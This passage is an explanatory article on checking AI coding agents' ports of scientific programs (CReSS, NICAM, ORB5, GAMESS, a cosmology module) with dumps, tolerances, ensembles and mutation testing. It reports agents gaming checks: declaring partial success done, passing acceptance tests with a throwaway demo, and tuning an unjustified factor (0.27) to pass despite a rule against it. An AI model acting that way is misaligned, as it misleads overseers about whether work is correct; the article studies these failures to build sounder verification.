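| `disptke` | Result that uses `exp`, `log` and `sqrt` | The CPU and GPU versions of these functions differ slightly, and subtracting nearly equal numbers magnified the difference |
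| `cloudcov` | Large relative error near zero | The reference was exactly 0 and the absolute difference was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

In simplified form, the branch in `bruntv` looks like this:

```fortran
if (t <= tlow) then    ! tlow = 233.16 K
  ! add a latent-heat correction
end if
```

Near 233, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.000015 apart. The CPU calculated a temperature of 233.16002 K, so the condition was false and the program skipped the correction. The GPU calculated the next number down, 233.16000 K, which equals the threshold, so the program applied the correction. The two temperatures differ by less than one part in ten million, about 1/150 of the limit, but the outputs differ by the full amount of the correction.

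The developers accepted all five differences for the typhoon scenario, but the size and number of the errors alone could not justify that decision. If the agent had mistyped `<=` as `<`, the kernel would also have failed only at the rare points where the temperature exactly equalled the threshold. To rule out such a bug, someone had to find the condition and trace the difference back to rounding.

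The formula itself caused the `cloudcov` failure. With a reference of 0, the error is 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ divided by 10⁻²⁰, or about two trillion. A floor of 10⁻²⁰ prevents division by zero but does not reflect how small a value must be before it stops mattering. With a floor of 0.01, the same difference would give an error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ and pass. Any difference up to 10⁻⁷ in values smaller than 0.01 would also pass. A difference of that size may be harmless for a cloud fraction and serious for a concentration of ice.

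After putting the kernels back into the full program, the team compared the highest and lowest pressure perturbations with reference values from the developers. Each had to agree to within a relative error of 10⁻⁴, and the actual errors were 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. This check uses only two values from 100 million grid points, and an error in rainfall might not affect them within half an hour, so the kernel checks are the main evidence that the port is correct.

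Those checks could also miss errors. In one standalone program, the agent left out a branch that the kernel used earlier in the simulation but not on its last call. The dumped data never exercised that branch, so the kernel passed and the error appeared only in the full run. The team had kept the CPU version of every kernel and could switch between versions, which helped them narrow down the source of such failures. Dumping every call would have covered the branch, but the data for a single time step took up more than 400 GB. Hoshino and colleagues therefore describe the result as a port validated for one scenario, not for everything CReSS can do.

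Extracting the kernels and building the CPU test programs took more than half of the development time. The whole project used about 100 hours of interactive supercomputer sessions over three months. The agent had to insert dump code in more than 2,000 places, so even a 99% success rate would have left about 20 mistakes. Each new dump run took about an hour, and the agent tended to fix only the variable that had failed and immediately start another run. In trials with 15 kernels, some attempts needed five or seven dump runs. After the team told the agent to look for similar problems before rerunning, every successful attempt needed one to three.

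The trials also showed why an agent should not decide when the checks are complete. In five attempts, the agent received the full rules only in its first session, and later sessions relied on progress reports. Two of these attempts failed, and in one of them the agent treated partial success as enough and tried to move on before all 15 kernels had passed. In another five attempts, the rules stayed in files that every session could read, and all five succeeded. A script that counts the passing kernels would make it even harder for an agent to move on too early.

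### Three levels of checking for a climate model

Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026), in *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*, ported NICAM, a global atmosphere model, from Fortran to C++ with Kokkos. They used Claude Code, mainly with Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The agent worked through about 140,000 lines of Fortran and produced 35,000 lines of C++, which cover the core equations of motion and seven physics packages. It translated directly to Kokkos, so the team had no intermediate C version for the final code to match bit for bit. They checked single routines, short runs of the whole model and finally a large ensemble.

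For single routines, the agent dumped inputs and outputs from the Fortran model, much as in CReSS. An output passed if its relative error was at most 10⁻¹³ or its absolute error at most 10⁻¹², and many agreed to about 10⁻¹⁵. Some intermediate quantities were too sensitive to rounding to meet these limits. The team documented each exception and applied strict limits to the results that depended on it.

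NICAM's relative limit is a hundred million times smaller than the one for CReSS, but it is looser relative to the precision of the numbers each model uses. NICAM uses double precision, and its limit allows a difference of about 450 times the relative spacing between double-precision numbers. The CReSS limit allows about 80 times the spacing in single precision. A maintainer who copies a tolerance from another project has to take the number format into account.

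NICAM's absolute limit avoids the problem that `cloudcov` had with zeros, but how strict it is depends on the variable's units. An error of 10⁻¹² is negligible for a temperature of 280 K. For a field with values around 10⁻¹⁰, the same error is 1%, and a routine could replace values below 10⁻¹² with zero and still pass. A separate limit for each variable would prevent this, but someone has to choose those limits.

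After finishing a module or physics package, the team ran the whole model for 30 or 60 time steps and compared its fields and its energy and mass budgets with those of the Fortran version. One of these runs revealed a systematic error in the infrared radiation reaching the ground, even though all the physics packages had passed the tests of their individual routines. Those tests took the surface temperature from the Fortran dumps, so the routines always received the right value. In the full model, the initialisation code had to reconstruct that temperature, but the port lacked this step. A test of an individual routine cannot detect a fault in code that the dumped inputs replace, however strict its limit.

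At each of these milestones, a person also reviewed the organisation of the code and the order in which routines ran. Routine tests cannot check this order because they run each routine separately. If `heat` runs before `rain` in the toy model, `rain` uses the warmed air. If an agent swaps the two calls, `rain` uses the temperature from before the heating, but each routine still passes its own test. After 30 steps, the difference might be too small to notice in the fields, but a reviewer can easily see the swapped calls in the main loop without reading the routines.

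The ensemble test came last. The team made 100 starting states by changing temperatures at random by up to 10⁻¹⁰ K, then ran both versions from each state for ten simulated days. They summarised the second half of each run with 59 quantities, including budget terms and global means. To compare these, they calculated a z-score:

z = (x − reference mean) / reference standard deviation

Here x is the value from one run, and the reference mean and standard deviation come from the Fortran ensemble. Suppose the Fortran runs average a surface temperature of 288.40 K, with a standard deviation of 0.02 K. A run of the port that gives 288.43 K has z = 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5, which is unremarkable. A run that gives 288.50 K has z = 5, which is far outside the usual spread.

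A single score outside the range −2 to 2 is no reason to reject a port. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 95.4% fall within that range, so a correct run should have two or three of its 59 quantities outside it. In NICAM, 95.3% of each version's 5,900 scores fell within the range, and the median run had two quantities outside. The team scored each Fortran run against the other 99, so that no run influenced its own reference.

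A real error in one quantity can barely change the overall percentage. If the port shifted one quantity by a standard deviation in every run, about 16 of that quantity's 100 scores would fall outside the range instead of about five, but the percentage for all 5,900 scores would change by only 0.2 points. The shift is much easier to see in the distribution for that quantity, and Ren and colleagues plotted all 59 distributions side by side. They found substantial overlap but did not use the CESM test's formal pass-or-fail procedure. Their result supports agreement in these global quantities over ten days, but it cannot rule out regional errors that cancel out or a slow drift over years.

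Ren and colleagues did not record their working hours, but they counted 797 instructions to the agent, more than a third of them during the verification and ensemble stages. They frequently audited the work and later thought some of these exchanges had been unnecessary. Human review and the usage caps on their subscription were the two main limits on progress.

### Deciding on each change as it arrives

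In a long port, many changes arrive before the program can pass a final test, so the maintainer needs a rule for accepting unfinished work. Sadr, Lanti and colleagues (2026) describe one in *ORB5X*, from their translation of ORB5, a Fortran code that simulates plasma in fusion devices, into C++ with Kokkos. After each small change, they compared the output files with those from the Fortran code, dataset by dataset. They accepted the change only if it reduced the number or size of the discrepancies, or left them the same and made the next step of the port possible.

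The tests ran in a fixed order. The first run used one CPU process, to expose wrong indices, loop bounds and formulas. The next used several processes, which added the exchange of data between them. A GPU run could then reveal missing copies between CPU and GPU memory, and a run on several GPUs tested both the data exchange and the memory copies. Each run added only one or two new sources of error, so a failure had few possible causes. When a discrepancy appeared, the agent received the affected datasets and the recent patch, and proposed a small fix or a further test. A developer reviewed each patch and selected the useful parts.

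This rule makes steady progress possible and keeps the agent from arguing that its code looks right. It can also reject a correct fix when two errors partly cancel, because correcting only one makes the agreement worse. A developer who understands the routine may need to allow this temporary setback and record the reason. The rule also does not determine when the agreement is good enough to stop. For that, Sadr and colleagues compared complete runs of three plasma benchmarks and report agreement close to machine accuracy.

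### Recording present behaviour when tests are missing

Many research programs have no test suite that would detect a broken refactor, but the maintainer can use the program's present behaviour as the reference. Before the agent changes anything, someone chooses inputs, runs the old version and saves the outputs. The new version then has to reproduce them. Programmers call these checks characterisation tests because they record what a program does, whether or not it is right.

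Language models can write such tests quickly. In *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026) tried this on the user interface of a commercial web application, with about 19,000 lines of code and almost no tests. A stronger model planned the tests and cheaper models wrote them. The models produced 382 tests, totaling about 11,000 lines, and about 5,000 lines of supporting code in hours instead of weeks. The tests ran 78% of the branches in the modules that contained most of the logic.

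The agents then restructured the application, and could edit the tests only in rare cases, such as when a variable was renamed. The layer that had held 96% of the code shrank by 65% as its contents moved into new, separate modules, and the tested behaviour stayed the same. The study does not count defects that appeared later, so we don't know how much untested behaviour broke. A web interface also avoids the rounding and chaos that complicate tests of scientific code.

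Nearly 40% of the generated tests would have been useless without further checks. They ran the code and so raised coverage, but they did not fail when the code was wrong. The team found them through mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately introduces small errors into a program and reruns the tests. If no test fails, the tests are not checking the part that was changed. The script that alters translated MCFM files to see whether a benchmark result changes works on the same principle. For a numerical routine, flipping a sign or changing a coefficient by 1% quickly shows whether the recorded outputs are sensitive enough to reveal errors.

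Smolić and colleagues accepted a generated test if it passed on the existing code. If it failed, the model had a limited number of attempts to repair it before the team removed it. This keeps the suite consistent with the program, but a test may fail because it has found a bug. A developer inspected the failure logs after each round. For scientific code, the person doing this should know what the routine is supposed to calculate.

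When models write tests from faulty code, the tests tend to treat the faults as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which this reduced the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. Those figures come from benchmarks of single functions, and results may differ for larger programs. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also identifies tests whose expected results match faulty code as a central problem.

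During a refactor, it is acceptable for a test to record a bug, because the aim is to leave the results unchanged. But the test can later cause someone to reverse a correction. Suppose the old `rain` contains a wrong constant and produces 2.1 mm of rain where 1.8 mm would be right, and the test records 2.1 mm as the expected value. A year later a scientist corrects the constant, the test fails, and an agent told to make all the tests pass puts the wrong constant back. The maintainer can reduce this risk by labelling the tests as records of present behaviour, with the date and version, and by listing any values that experts already doubt.

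Some checks need no recorded output and can expose bugs that the old program already has. *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025) describes two for ocean models. One checks that the code uses physical units consistently, for example that it never adds a speed to a temperature. The other rotates the simulated region by 90 degrees and checks that the result is otherwise unchanged. A routine that confuses the two horizontal directions would probably fail the second check, even if the recorded output contained the same error.

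### The choices that need a domain expert

Agents can write the dump code, run the comparisons and calculate the statistics, as they did for CReSS and NICAM, but someone who knows the science still has to choose the scenarios. A coverage tool would show that the typhoon simulation skipped 225 of the 387 parallel regions in CReSS, but not which of those regions other users depend on or which weather would make a kernel take an unusual branch. Fusion researchers can use established cases, such as the three benchmarks for ORB5X, which cover turbulence and two kinds of waves driven by fast particles. In a field without agreed benchmarks, the expert has to assemble a set.

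The choice of quantities to compare determines which errors the check can detect. The team found the missing temperature step in NICAM because they compared energy budgets, which include radiation at the surface. Pressure extremes, the measure used for CReSS, might not have revealed it in such a short run. Budgets are useful in many models because conservation laws apply in all weather, but an expert has to know which budgets the original program closes and which it only approximates.

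A sensible tolerance lies between the rounding noise and the smallest error that would matter to the science, preferably close to the noise. An agent can measure the noise by running the old program with a harmless change, such as a different compiler option, and recording how far the output moves. The expert estimates the smallest error that matters. If the noise is larger than that error, comparing single runs cannot show whether the new program is acceptable, and the maintainer needs shorter runs or an ensemble.

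Failures close to the limit need the most expertise. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) reports that the developers needed equal measures of data analysis, climate science, experience with the code and intuition to find the cause of one CESM ensemble test failure. An agent can give the expert a much smaller question by narrowing the search to one kernel and one condition. In the CReSS port, only five of the 162 kernels had to go to the model's developers.

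## Finding where the automated checks cannot see errors

Even a strict comparison misses some errors, and a maintainer who plans to rely on one has to find out which. The best-documented case is the conversion of GAMESS, the quantum chemistry package. Its team required identical printed results, but one serious error got past the agents' own tests, and another affected both sides of a comparison, so the outputs matched.

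### How the GAMESS team divided the work

Work on GAMESS began in 1977, and most of its code still has the fixed-column layout of Fortran 77. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization*, by Yuzhong Shen and three colleagues, describes how Claude Code agents converted twelve files, with 56,448 lines and 225 subroutines, to Fortran 2008. These files calculate the repulsion between electrons, which nearly everything else in the package depends on.

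The agents were sessions of the same tool, with different instructions for each of three roles. A conversion agent rewrote each file, logged its changes, wrote a test program and saved the reference output from the old version. A testing agent compiled both versions, compared them and added difficult numerical cases. A review agent checked the style rules. One rule required the agents to keep every COMMON block, Fortran 77's global storage, and mark it for later work. The review agent counted the blocks and the markers, so a skipped block would show up as a mismatch. Agents also wrote the specification files and revised them as new cases came up.

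People wrote no code. They approved shell commands, sorted out the build settings and decided whether results were acceptable. Each merge needed two human approvals and a passing continuous integration run.

Each converted file went through three sets of tests. The agent's test program called the new routines with made-up inputs, about 255,000 cases over the twelve files. The team then built GAMESS with that one file replaced and ran 51 full calculations, consisting of the package's 49 standard tests and two extra ones. A script removed timings and other lines that vary between runs, and the remaining energies, gradients and convergence messages had to match the old program's exactly. Finally, the maintainers' Jenkins suite ran 49 tests per file and checked whether the results matched the values shipped with GAMESS within a tolerance.

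All twelve files eventually passed, with no difference in the chemistry across 612 full calculations. Validating them took seven and a half hours. The main comparison checks printed text, although the team calls it bit-for-bit. A change in the twelfth decimal place counts as a failure, but the comparison would miss an error in digits that GAMESS does not print or in a line that the script removes.

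### A faithful translation that was wrong

Eleven of the twelve files were arithmetically correct on the first attempt. The other contained an old programming trick. GAMESS saves memory by packing four index numbers into one 64-bit word, 16 bits for each. In simplified form, the original code looks like this:

```fortran
double precision ix(*)
ix(n) = ishft(i,48) + ishft(j,32) + ishft(k,16) + l
```

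`ishft` shifts a number's bits to the left, so `i` ends up in the top 16 bits, `j` in the next 16, and so on. The result is an integer, but the code declares `ix` as real because GAMESS uses the same memory for the values of the integrals. The old program wrote the packed bits through this name and worked despite the wrong type. The agent translated the declaration to `real(real64) :: ix(*)`, the modern form of the same declaration. The new file compiled and met every style rule.

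Using the wrong type can corrupt packed orbital indices. For example, when the indices 3, 2, 1 and 1 are packed into an integer, the four parts of the word contain those values. If the program converts the packed value to a real number, the computer stores it as an exponent and a fraction instead. A routine that then reads the word in four parts gets 17160, 16, 8 and 8, and looks for orbitals that do not exist.

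The agent had translated literally, so an instruction to do so, like the one for the FESOM2 port, would not have prevented this mistake. The team expects a conventional rule-based converter would have made the same one. To avoid it, the agent would have had to notice that the declaration contradicted how the program used the array.

The test program ran 10,000 trials without reaching the faulty code. That code runs only when a long series of integrals overflows a buffer, as happens in a real calculation, and the trials never produced such a series. The first standard test exposed the error after one iteration, when the energy was −61.29 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) instead of the old program's −37.17. The energy then stuck at −68.157, and the run stopped with an error. Even a very loose tolerance would have caught a difference that large, so running a realistic calculation mattered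 more here than comparing results to twelve decimal places.

The agent found the faulty routine by bisection. It put original subroutines back into the file, recompiled and checked whether the error disappeared. If each round rules out about half of the remaining subroutines, five rounds narrow 38 down to about one, which fits the five rounds the team reports. The agent wrote a 113-line Python script for this search during the investigation. Declaring `ix` as a 64-bit integer fixed the error.

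The agent then added a rule to the style guide to check every place where the code packs labels with `ishft` and make sure the receiving array has an integer type. All later sessions loaded this rule. Applying it to the finished files revealed two more errors in the file the agent had just repaired. One other file packed labels this way, and it did so correctly. In all, six lines out of 55,916 were wrong.

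A rule written after a failure protects only against failures of that kind. Someone who has worked on GAMESS for years probably knows about the packed labels and similar tricks, and would need about an hour to list them in the specification file before the agent starts.

### When both sides share a mistake

The second error involved a compiler flag, `-fdefault-integer-8`, which makes ordinary integers eight bytes long instead of four. For three of the files, an agent had built the test program and saved its reference output before the flag became standard across the build, and it had compiled the new version without the flag too. The outputs matched, so the tests passed. When the team later regenerated the outputs with the flag, 26, 36 and 105 pairs of lines changed.

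This was a shared-cause error, a mistake that affects both sides of a comparison, so that the comparison cannot show it. Three lines of Fortran are enough to reproduce one:

```fortran
integer :: n
n = 50000
print *, n*n
```

The right answer is 2,500,000,000. A four-byte integer can hold nothing above 2,147,483,647, and on most machines the product wraps round to −1,794,967,296. Suppose this is both the old code and a perfect translation of it. The verdict then depends on how each side was compiled:

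| Reference output | New version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Without flag: −1,794,967,296 | Without flag: −1,794,967,296 | Pass, and both are wrong |
| Without flag: −1,794,967,296 | With flag: 2,500,000,000 | Fail, although the new version is right |
| With flag: 2,500,000,000 | Without flag: −1,794,967,296 | Fail, and the new version is wrong |
| With flag: 2,500,000,000 | With flag: 2,500,000,000 | Pass, and both are right |

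The GAMESS tests started in the first row. The error was found when people standardised the build and the comparison moved to the second row. More test cases would not have exposed it, because both sides of the comparison would have agreed on those too. Similarly, the NICAM tests did not reveal a missing initialisation step because they took the missing value from the old program.

Shared mistakes can also come from a misunderstanding. If an agent wrongly thinks that a routine expects temperatures in Celsius, it will write both the routine and the test in Celsius, and the test will pass. *LQCDMaster* (2026) describes an agent that writes programs for lattice quantum chromodynamics, the numerical study of quarks and gluons. Several of the agent's calculations for baryons, such as protons, passed the syntax checks and ran without errors but gave different numbers from expert-written reference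 programs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which covers agents that write finite element programs, recommends a check outside the coder's own work, with expected results that are independently justified.

### Faults in the test harness

The GAMESS team also found three faults in the scripts that ran the tests. One script did not recognise one format of timing line and reported clean runs as failures. Another silently miscounted its arguments. A third could not find the input for the one test stored outside the usual directory.

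False failures can do harm even though they err on the side of caution. A reviewer who has traced three failures in a row to a broken script will be tempted to dismiss the fourth. Worse, an agent may change correct code until the faulty test passes.

Tests of scientific code seem especially prone to error. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) re-examined a well-known benchmark of scientific programming and found 262 defects in its tasks, tests and reference answers, including a sign error in one reference answer. Of these defects, 192 could make a correct solution fail, and recognising 150 of the 192 took knowledge of physics or mathematics. So when a test fails and the agent reports that the test is wrong, the agent may be right, and someone who knows the science has to check.

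The maintainer can remove most false failures before the agent starts. When running the old program twice to check whether its output is reproducible, the maintainer can put the second run through the whole harness as if it were the new version. Any failure not caused by varying output is then a fault in the harness. The harness must also treat missing output as a failure. If a calculation crashes before it prints an energy, a script that only looks for differing energies may miss the crash.

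### A reference outside the agent's reach

An audit of the checks can start with where the expected results came from. At least one set should predate the agent's work or come from someone else. In the GAMESS project, this was the Jenkins suite, whose expected values came with the package. For the exact comparison, agents had saved the reference output from a build of the old program. The Jenkins suite was the looser check but the more independent one, which is a good reason to run both.

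When a program has no tests, someone has to choose which of its current results to save for comparison. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes moving 40,000 lines of a Fortran 77 reservoir simulator, which had no test suite, to C++ for an energy company. Before migrating any code, the team built a harness that saved the Fortran program's state and compared it with the C++ version's at the end of a run and at intermediate points picked by the client's reservoir engineers. Mistral is describing its own product and gives no count of errors, but choosing the intermediate points is a sensible use of an engineer's time.

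A faulty build can make the saved output wrong, so the maintainer should store the compiler version, flags and input files with the output, and produce it a second time in a different way. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which turned 27 scientific codes into tasks for agents, ran the same source in another legitimate build where possible to help set tolerances. A second build with its own settings could also have revealed the missing integer flag in GAMESS.

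The agent must not be able to edit the expected results or the tests that use them. Agents given access to the tests can pass them without building what was requested. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents were asked to write a software library. When they could run the acceptance tests while working, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing.

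Tampering with tests does not seem routine in ordinary software work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects and found that those with agent involvement modified and deleted existing tests less often than those without. The comparison covers only merged changes, so it misses any tampering that reviewers rejected. Locking the test files is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and one altered reference value can hide an error for years.

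The tests and reference output can be kept in a separate repository that the agent can read but not write, and continuous integration can run them from there. If an expected value has to change, a person changes it in a separate pull request. Geng and colleagues go further and hide the final check from agents. They fixed the checks before they wrote the tasks, and agents submit their work to a private verifier. Because an agent needs some visible tests for debugging, a maintainer can hold back just a few realistic cases for the merge decision.

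The agent's own report that its tests pass is weak evidence that its code is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at 893 runs in which an agent based on the model Qwen3.6-27B repaired software and passed a test that it had chosen to run. In about half of them, the agent had chosen the file that contained the hidden acceptance tests, yet 28% of those repairs still failed the hidden tests. The submitted code may also differ from the code that was tested. The finite element project's submission gate checked whether the latest run had finished without an error, but not whether that run had used the submitted code. Continuous integration avoids this problem if it tests the exact commit that will be merged.

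### Measuring which code the tests run

A coverage tool records which lines and branches of a program run during a test. Running one takes little expert time, and the maintainer can do it on the old program before an agent changes anything. For GAMESS, a coverage report on the 10,000 trials would have listed the code behind the buffer overflow as never executed.

As with CReSS, someone then has to judge what the unexecuted code is for. Chemists label groups of orbitals s, p, d, f and g, in order of increasingly complicated shape. Parts of the converted code handle orbitals up to g, but 50 of the 51 full calculations use none beyond d. The remaining one, a calculation on water that the team added, is the only full calculation that tests the integrals for f and g orbitals, and a single molecule is weak evidence that they are correct.

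The other limits of the GAMESS result also mostly concern coverage. The team ran the standard and Jenkins tests but not the extended suites that GAMESS provides, so errors could remain in code that only those suites reach. All the systematic tests ran on one desktop workstation, not on the clusters where many chemists use the program. The agents used only Claude models, from four generations. When the paper appeared, none of the converted files had gone into the production version. The team promised results from the extended suite in a later paper, which does not seem to have come out yet. Until it does, the 612 clean runs are good evidence that the conversion works for ordinary calculations, but little evidence that it works for unusual ones.

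Tests with full coverage can still miss errors, as a linear algebra example in *SciCode-Verified* shows. In one test, a routine had to build six vectors, one after another, from a starting vector and a matrix. The starting vector and the matrix were both symmetric, so only four independent vectors existed, and the test could not properly check the last two steps. Using an asymmetric starting vector fixed the test. A coverage tool would not have shown the problem, because the routine had run.

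### Planting errors to see whether the tests catch them

Mutation testing, which exposed the web application's useless tests, checks directly whether a test would detect an error by planting one in the code. Richard DeMillo and colleagues introduced the method in 1978. It usually produces a mutation score, which *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) defines as the share of planted errors that the tests catch.

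*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) calls such checks falsification tests because they are attempts to refute the assumption that the test suite works. Barnes considers them especially important when one agent has written both the code and its tests.

The largest such study of numerical code comes from Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*. They examined KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write GPU routines. Its check runs each routine on five random inputs and allows a difference of 0.01, absolute and relative combined. Du and colleagues planted 10,303 errors in correct routines for 188 problems. They scored the check only on the 7,384 errors for which they could find some valid input that made the routine fail. The check missed 16.9% of them, and the share varied greatly with the kind of error:

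| Kind of planted error | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus changed to minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes of an array swapped | 14.4% |
| Semantic | A tie for the maximum resolved differently | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last elements of an array skipped | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads no longer wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Precision | A sum kept in half precision | 78.6% |

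Someone who tested this check by flipping a few signs would have found it nearly perfect. The planted errors therefore have to resemble the mistakes the work is likely to cause. A port to GPUs is likely to introduce skipped elements, missing halos and wrong precision, while an invasive refactor can leave a routine reading an outdated copy of a variable or put two calls in the wrong order. For GAMESS, the maintainer could retype one of the packed arrays in each file that has them.

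Survivors also show what is wrong with a test. One KernelBench problem turns 393,216 numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The average fraction is 0.0000025, far below the permitted difference of 0.01, so a routine that returns only zeros passes. In other problems, all the inputs lie between 0 and 1. If a routine should replace negative numbers with zero and an agent deletes that step, tests with such inputs cannot detect the deletion, however many random inputs they use.

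Larger and more varied inputs expose more errors, but past a point they also make checks reject correct routines. When Du and colleagues multiplied inputs of mixed sign by 300 in a sum of 4,096 terms, the large terms nearly cancelled and left mostly rounding error, so the check rejected a correct routine. Their rebuilt version of a published method, which tests routines with inputs of widely varying size, rejected correct routines 107 times. Choosing the inputs worked better. Two selected inputs per problem caught 94.8% of planted errors that had not been used to select them, while the five random inputs caught 82.9%. Better error limits also help. In *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a check that used calculated error bounds caught 116 of 124 planted errors in low-precision GPU code, while fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83.

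Some planted errors survive the tests because they don't change what the program does. In the C++ version of `heat`, changing the loop condition from `i < 1000` to `i != 1000` has no effect, because `i` starts at 0 and increases by one each time. A person or another program has to identify these equivalent mutants. They are the usual complaint about the method, though they may be less of a burden than is often thought. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) had a model write errors designed to pass the existing tests, then reviewed by hand the 65 that an extended set of tests also missed. Nine were equivalent and 49 were serious bugs in unusual cases. These were short textbook-style programs, and survivors in a climate model would take longer to judge.

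The method needs far more computing than expert time. The standard GAMESS tests take about 25 minutes, so testing one planted error in each of the 225 subroutines would take about 94 hours on a single machine, plus the time to rebuild the program. Many runs would end sooner, because each can stop at the first failing test. Agents can plant the errors and run the tests in separate copies of the repository, which Barnes recommends to keep the changes from interfering with each other. The code modernisation plugin for Claude Code already includes such a step, according to *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026). It introduces deliberate defects, checks whether the tests catch them and reports the rewrite as proven, partly proven or not proven. An agent that has misunderstood the code will probably not think of planting the error that matters, so a domain expert should contribute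 a few.

Testing a bug fix doesn't require planting an error, because the old code already contains one. A new test should fail on the old code and pass on the repaired version. Agents seldom check this unprompted. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found a recorded failure before the fix and a pass after it in only 8.7% of 5,439 patches that changed tests. Continuous integration can run this comparison automatically.

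A high mutation score does not guarantee that the tests will find real bugs. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) cites research in which the link between mutation score and real bug detection weakened sharply after controlling for test suite size. The list of surviving mutants, the deliberately introduced errors that no test caught, is more useful to a maintainer than the score. For each one, an expert can add a test that would catch the error, or decide that the routine is too hard to test and needs a person to read it.

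## Checking that correct results come from correct science

A program with a wrong formula can pass a good set of tests if someone has tuned the formula until the numbers agree. Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, describes an agent that did this while building a cosmology program under his supervision. Before that, the agent had spent more than half of the project's sessions adjusting code that could never have given the right answer. In both cases, Nguyen's knowledge of the physics led to the fix.

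### Fifteen issues in 57 sessions

In April 2026 Nguyen supervised Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, for 57 sessions over 12 working days. The agent wrote CLAX-PT, a module of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established C program, CLASS-PT, already did this calculation and supplied the reference output. Unlike the C program, CLAX-PT can calculate how its predictions respond to small changes in the inputs, which helps fit a theory to survey data.

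Nguyen set the rules before the agent wrote any code. Tests had to come first, every function had to match CLASS-PT, and a shared changelog recorded what each session had tried. The comparisons covered the standard set of cosmological parameters (numbers such as the density of matter) and several others. A written rule also banned fudge factors, meaning numbers tuned only to make a test pass.

He recorded 15 issues. The agent resolved 10 on its own, mostly mistakes in copying the method, such as a grid with the wrong spacing or an incomplete table of coefficients. The tests showed a clear difference, and the agent traced it by comparing intermediate values with the reference.

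Nguyen sped up two more by noticing that a result had the wrong size. In one, the code divided a wavenumber by *h*, a number near 0.67 used in cosmologists' units of distance, and then squared the quotient. This made one term about 2.2 times too large at every scale. The term's curve still had the right shape, so comparing shapes didn't reveal the error.

The last three needed Nguyen's judgment: replacing the code's structure, rejecting a tuned number and finding the formula that should replace it. These counts are approximate. His table lists the introduction of the tuned number among the events the agent handled alone, and he considers any total from 13 to 15 defensible.

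### A structure that could not represent the physics

Astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light as the universe expands. The galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes the redshift, so the calculated distance is slightly wrong. This distorts a map of galaxies only along the line of sight. CLAX-PT therefore has to predict the clustering averaged over all directions and two measures of how it varies with direction, for both matter and galaxies. These six outputs are called multipoles.

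The map also contains a faint pattern left by sound waves in the early universe. Large flows of matter have blurred this pattern, more strongly along the line of sight. The agent's code blurred the pattern equally in all directions. It used tables that had already combined the directions, a shortcut that works only if the blurring is the same in every direction.

A toy version with two directions shows why tuning could not repair this. Suppose the pattern has strength 1 across the line of sight and 2 along it. Blurring preserves 80% of the first and 50% of the second, but the code can apply only one percentage to both:

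| Share of the pattern preserved | Across | Along | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 80% across, 50% along | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Tuned to match the average: 60% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Tuned to match the difference: 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

No single percentage gets both of the last two columns right. The agent met the same obstacle in CLAX-PT, though it had many more coefficients to adjust. Errors in the six multipoles ranged from 8% to 86%, and for 33 sessions each fix improved one multipole while making another worse.

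In the full theory, blurring multiplies the pattern by exp(−Σ²k²), where k is larger for finer detail and Σ² depends on direction:

Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] σᵥ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1) σ_BAO²

Here μ is 0 across the line of sight and 1 along it, f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and the two σ² terms describe the flows of matter. Σ² equals σᵥ² across the line of sight and (1 + f)²σᵥ² along it, which is nearly three times as large if f is about 0.7.

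The agent had already seen code that handled this. In its first sessions it had mapped CLASS-PT without being asked and found two versions of the calculation, one with uniform blurring and one with blurring that depends on direction. It chose the simpler version, which was reasonable because the tests did not need the geometric corrections that the other version also handles. When the multipoles kept failing, Nguyen told the agent that the code's structure might be wrong and asked whether that structure could represent the physics at all. The agent defended its design and went back to adjusting coefficients.

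Nguyen then told the agent that the blurring depends on direction and proposed calculating the clustering at a set of angles before combining the results. The agent built this in one session. Errors in all six multipoles fell to 1–2% or lower, and four immediately met the 1% limit.

Nguyen concludes that the agent had the code it needed but could not come up with the physical question that would have led it to that code. He did not test whether pointing the agent to the other version would have been enough. If it was, a colleague who knew the source code but little cosmology could have ended the stall.

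### The number 0.27

Two multipoles were still wrong by 1% to 2%. The agent traced the error to a formula for the blurred pattern. It multiplied a correction in that formula by an adjustable number, α, and tried values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.27, all nine of the module's outputs came within 1% of the reference. The tests passed, and the agent committed the change.

The instructions had prohibited fudge factors from the start, but the agent did not flag α as a violation because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. Nguyen asked what α stood for in the theory, or whether it came from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it had neither a derivation nor a source for α.

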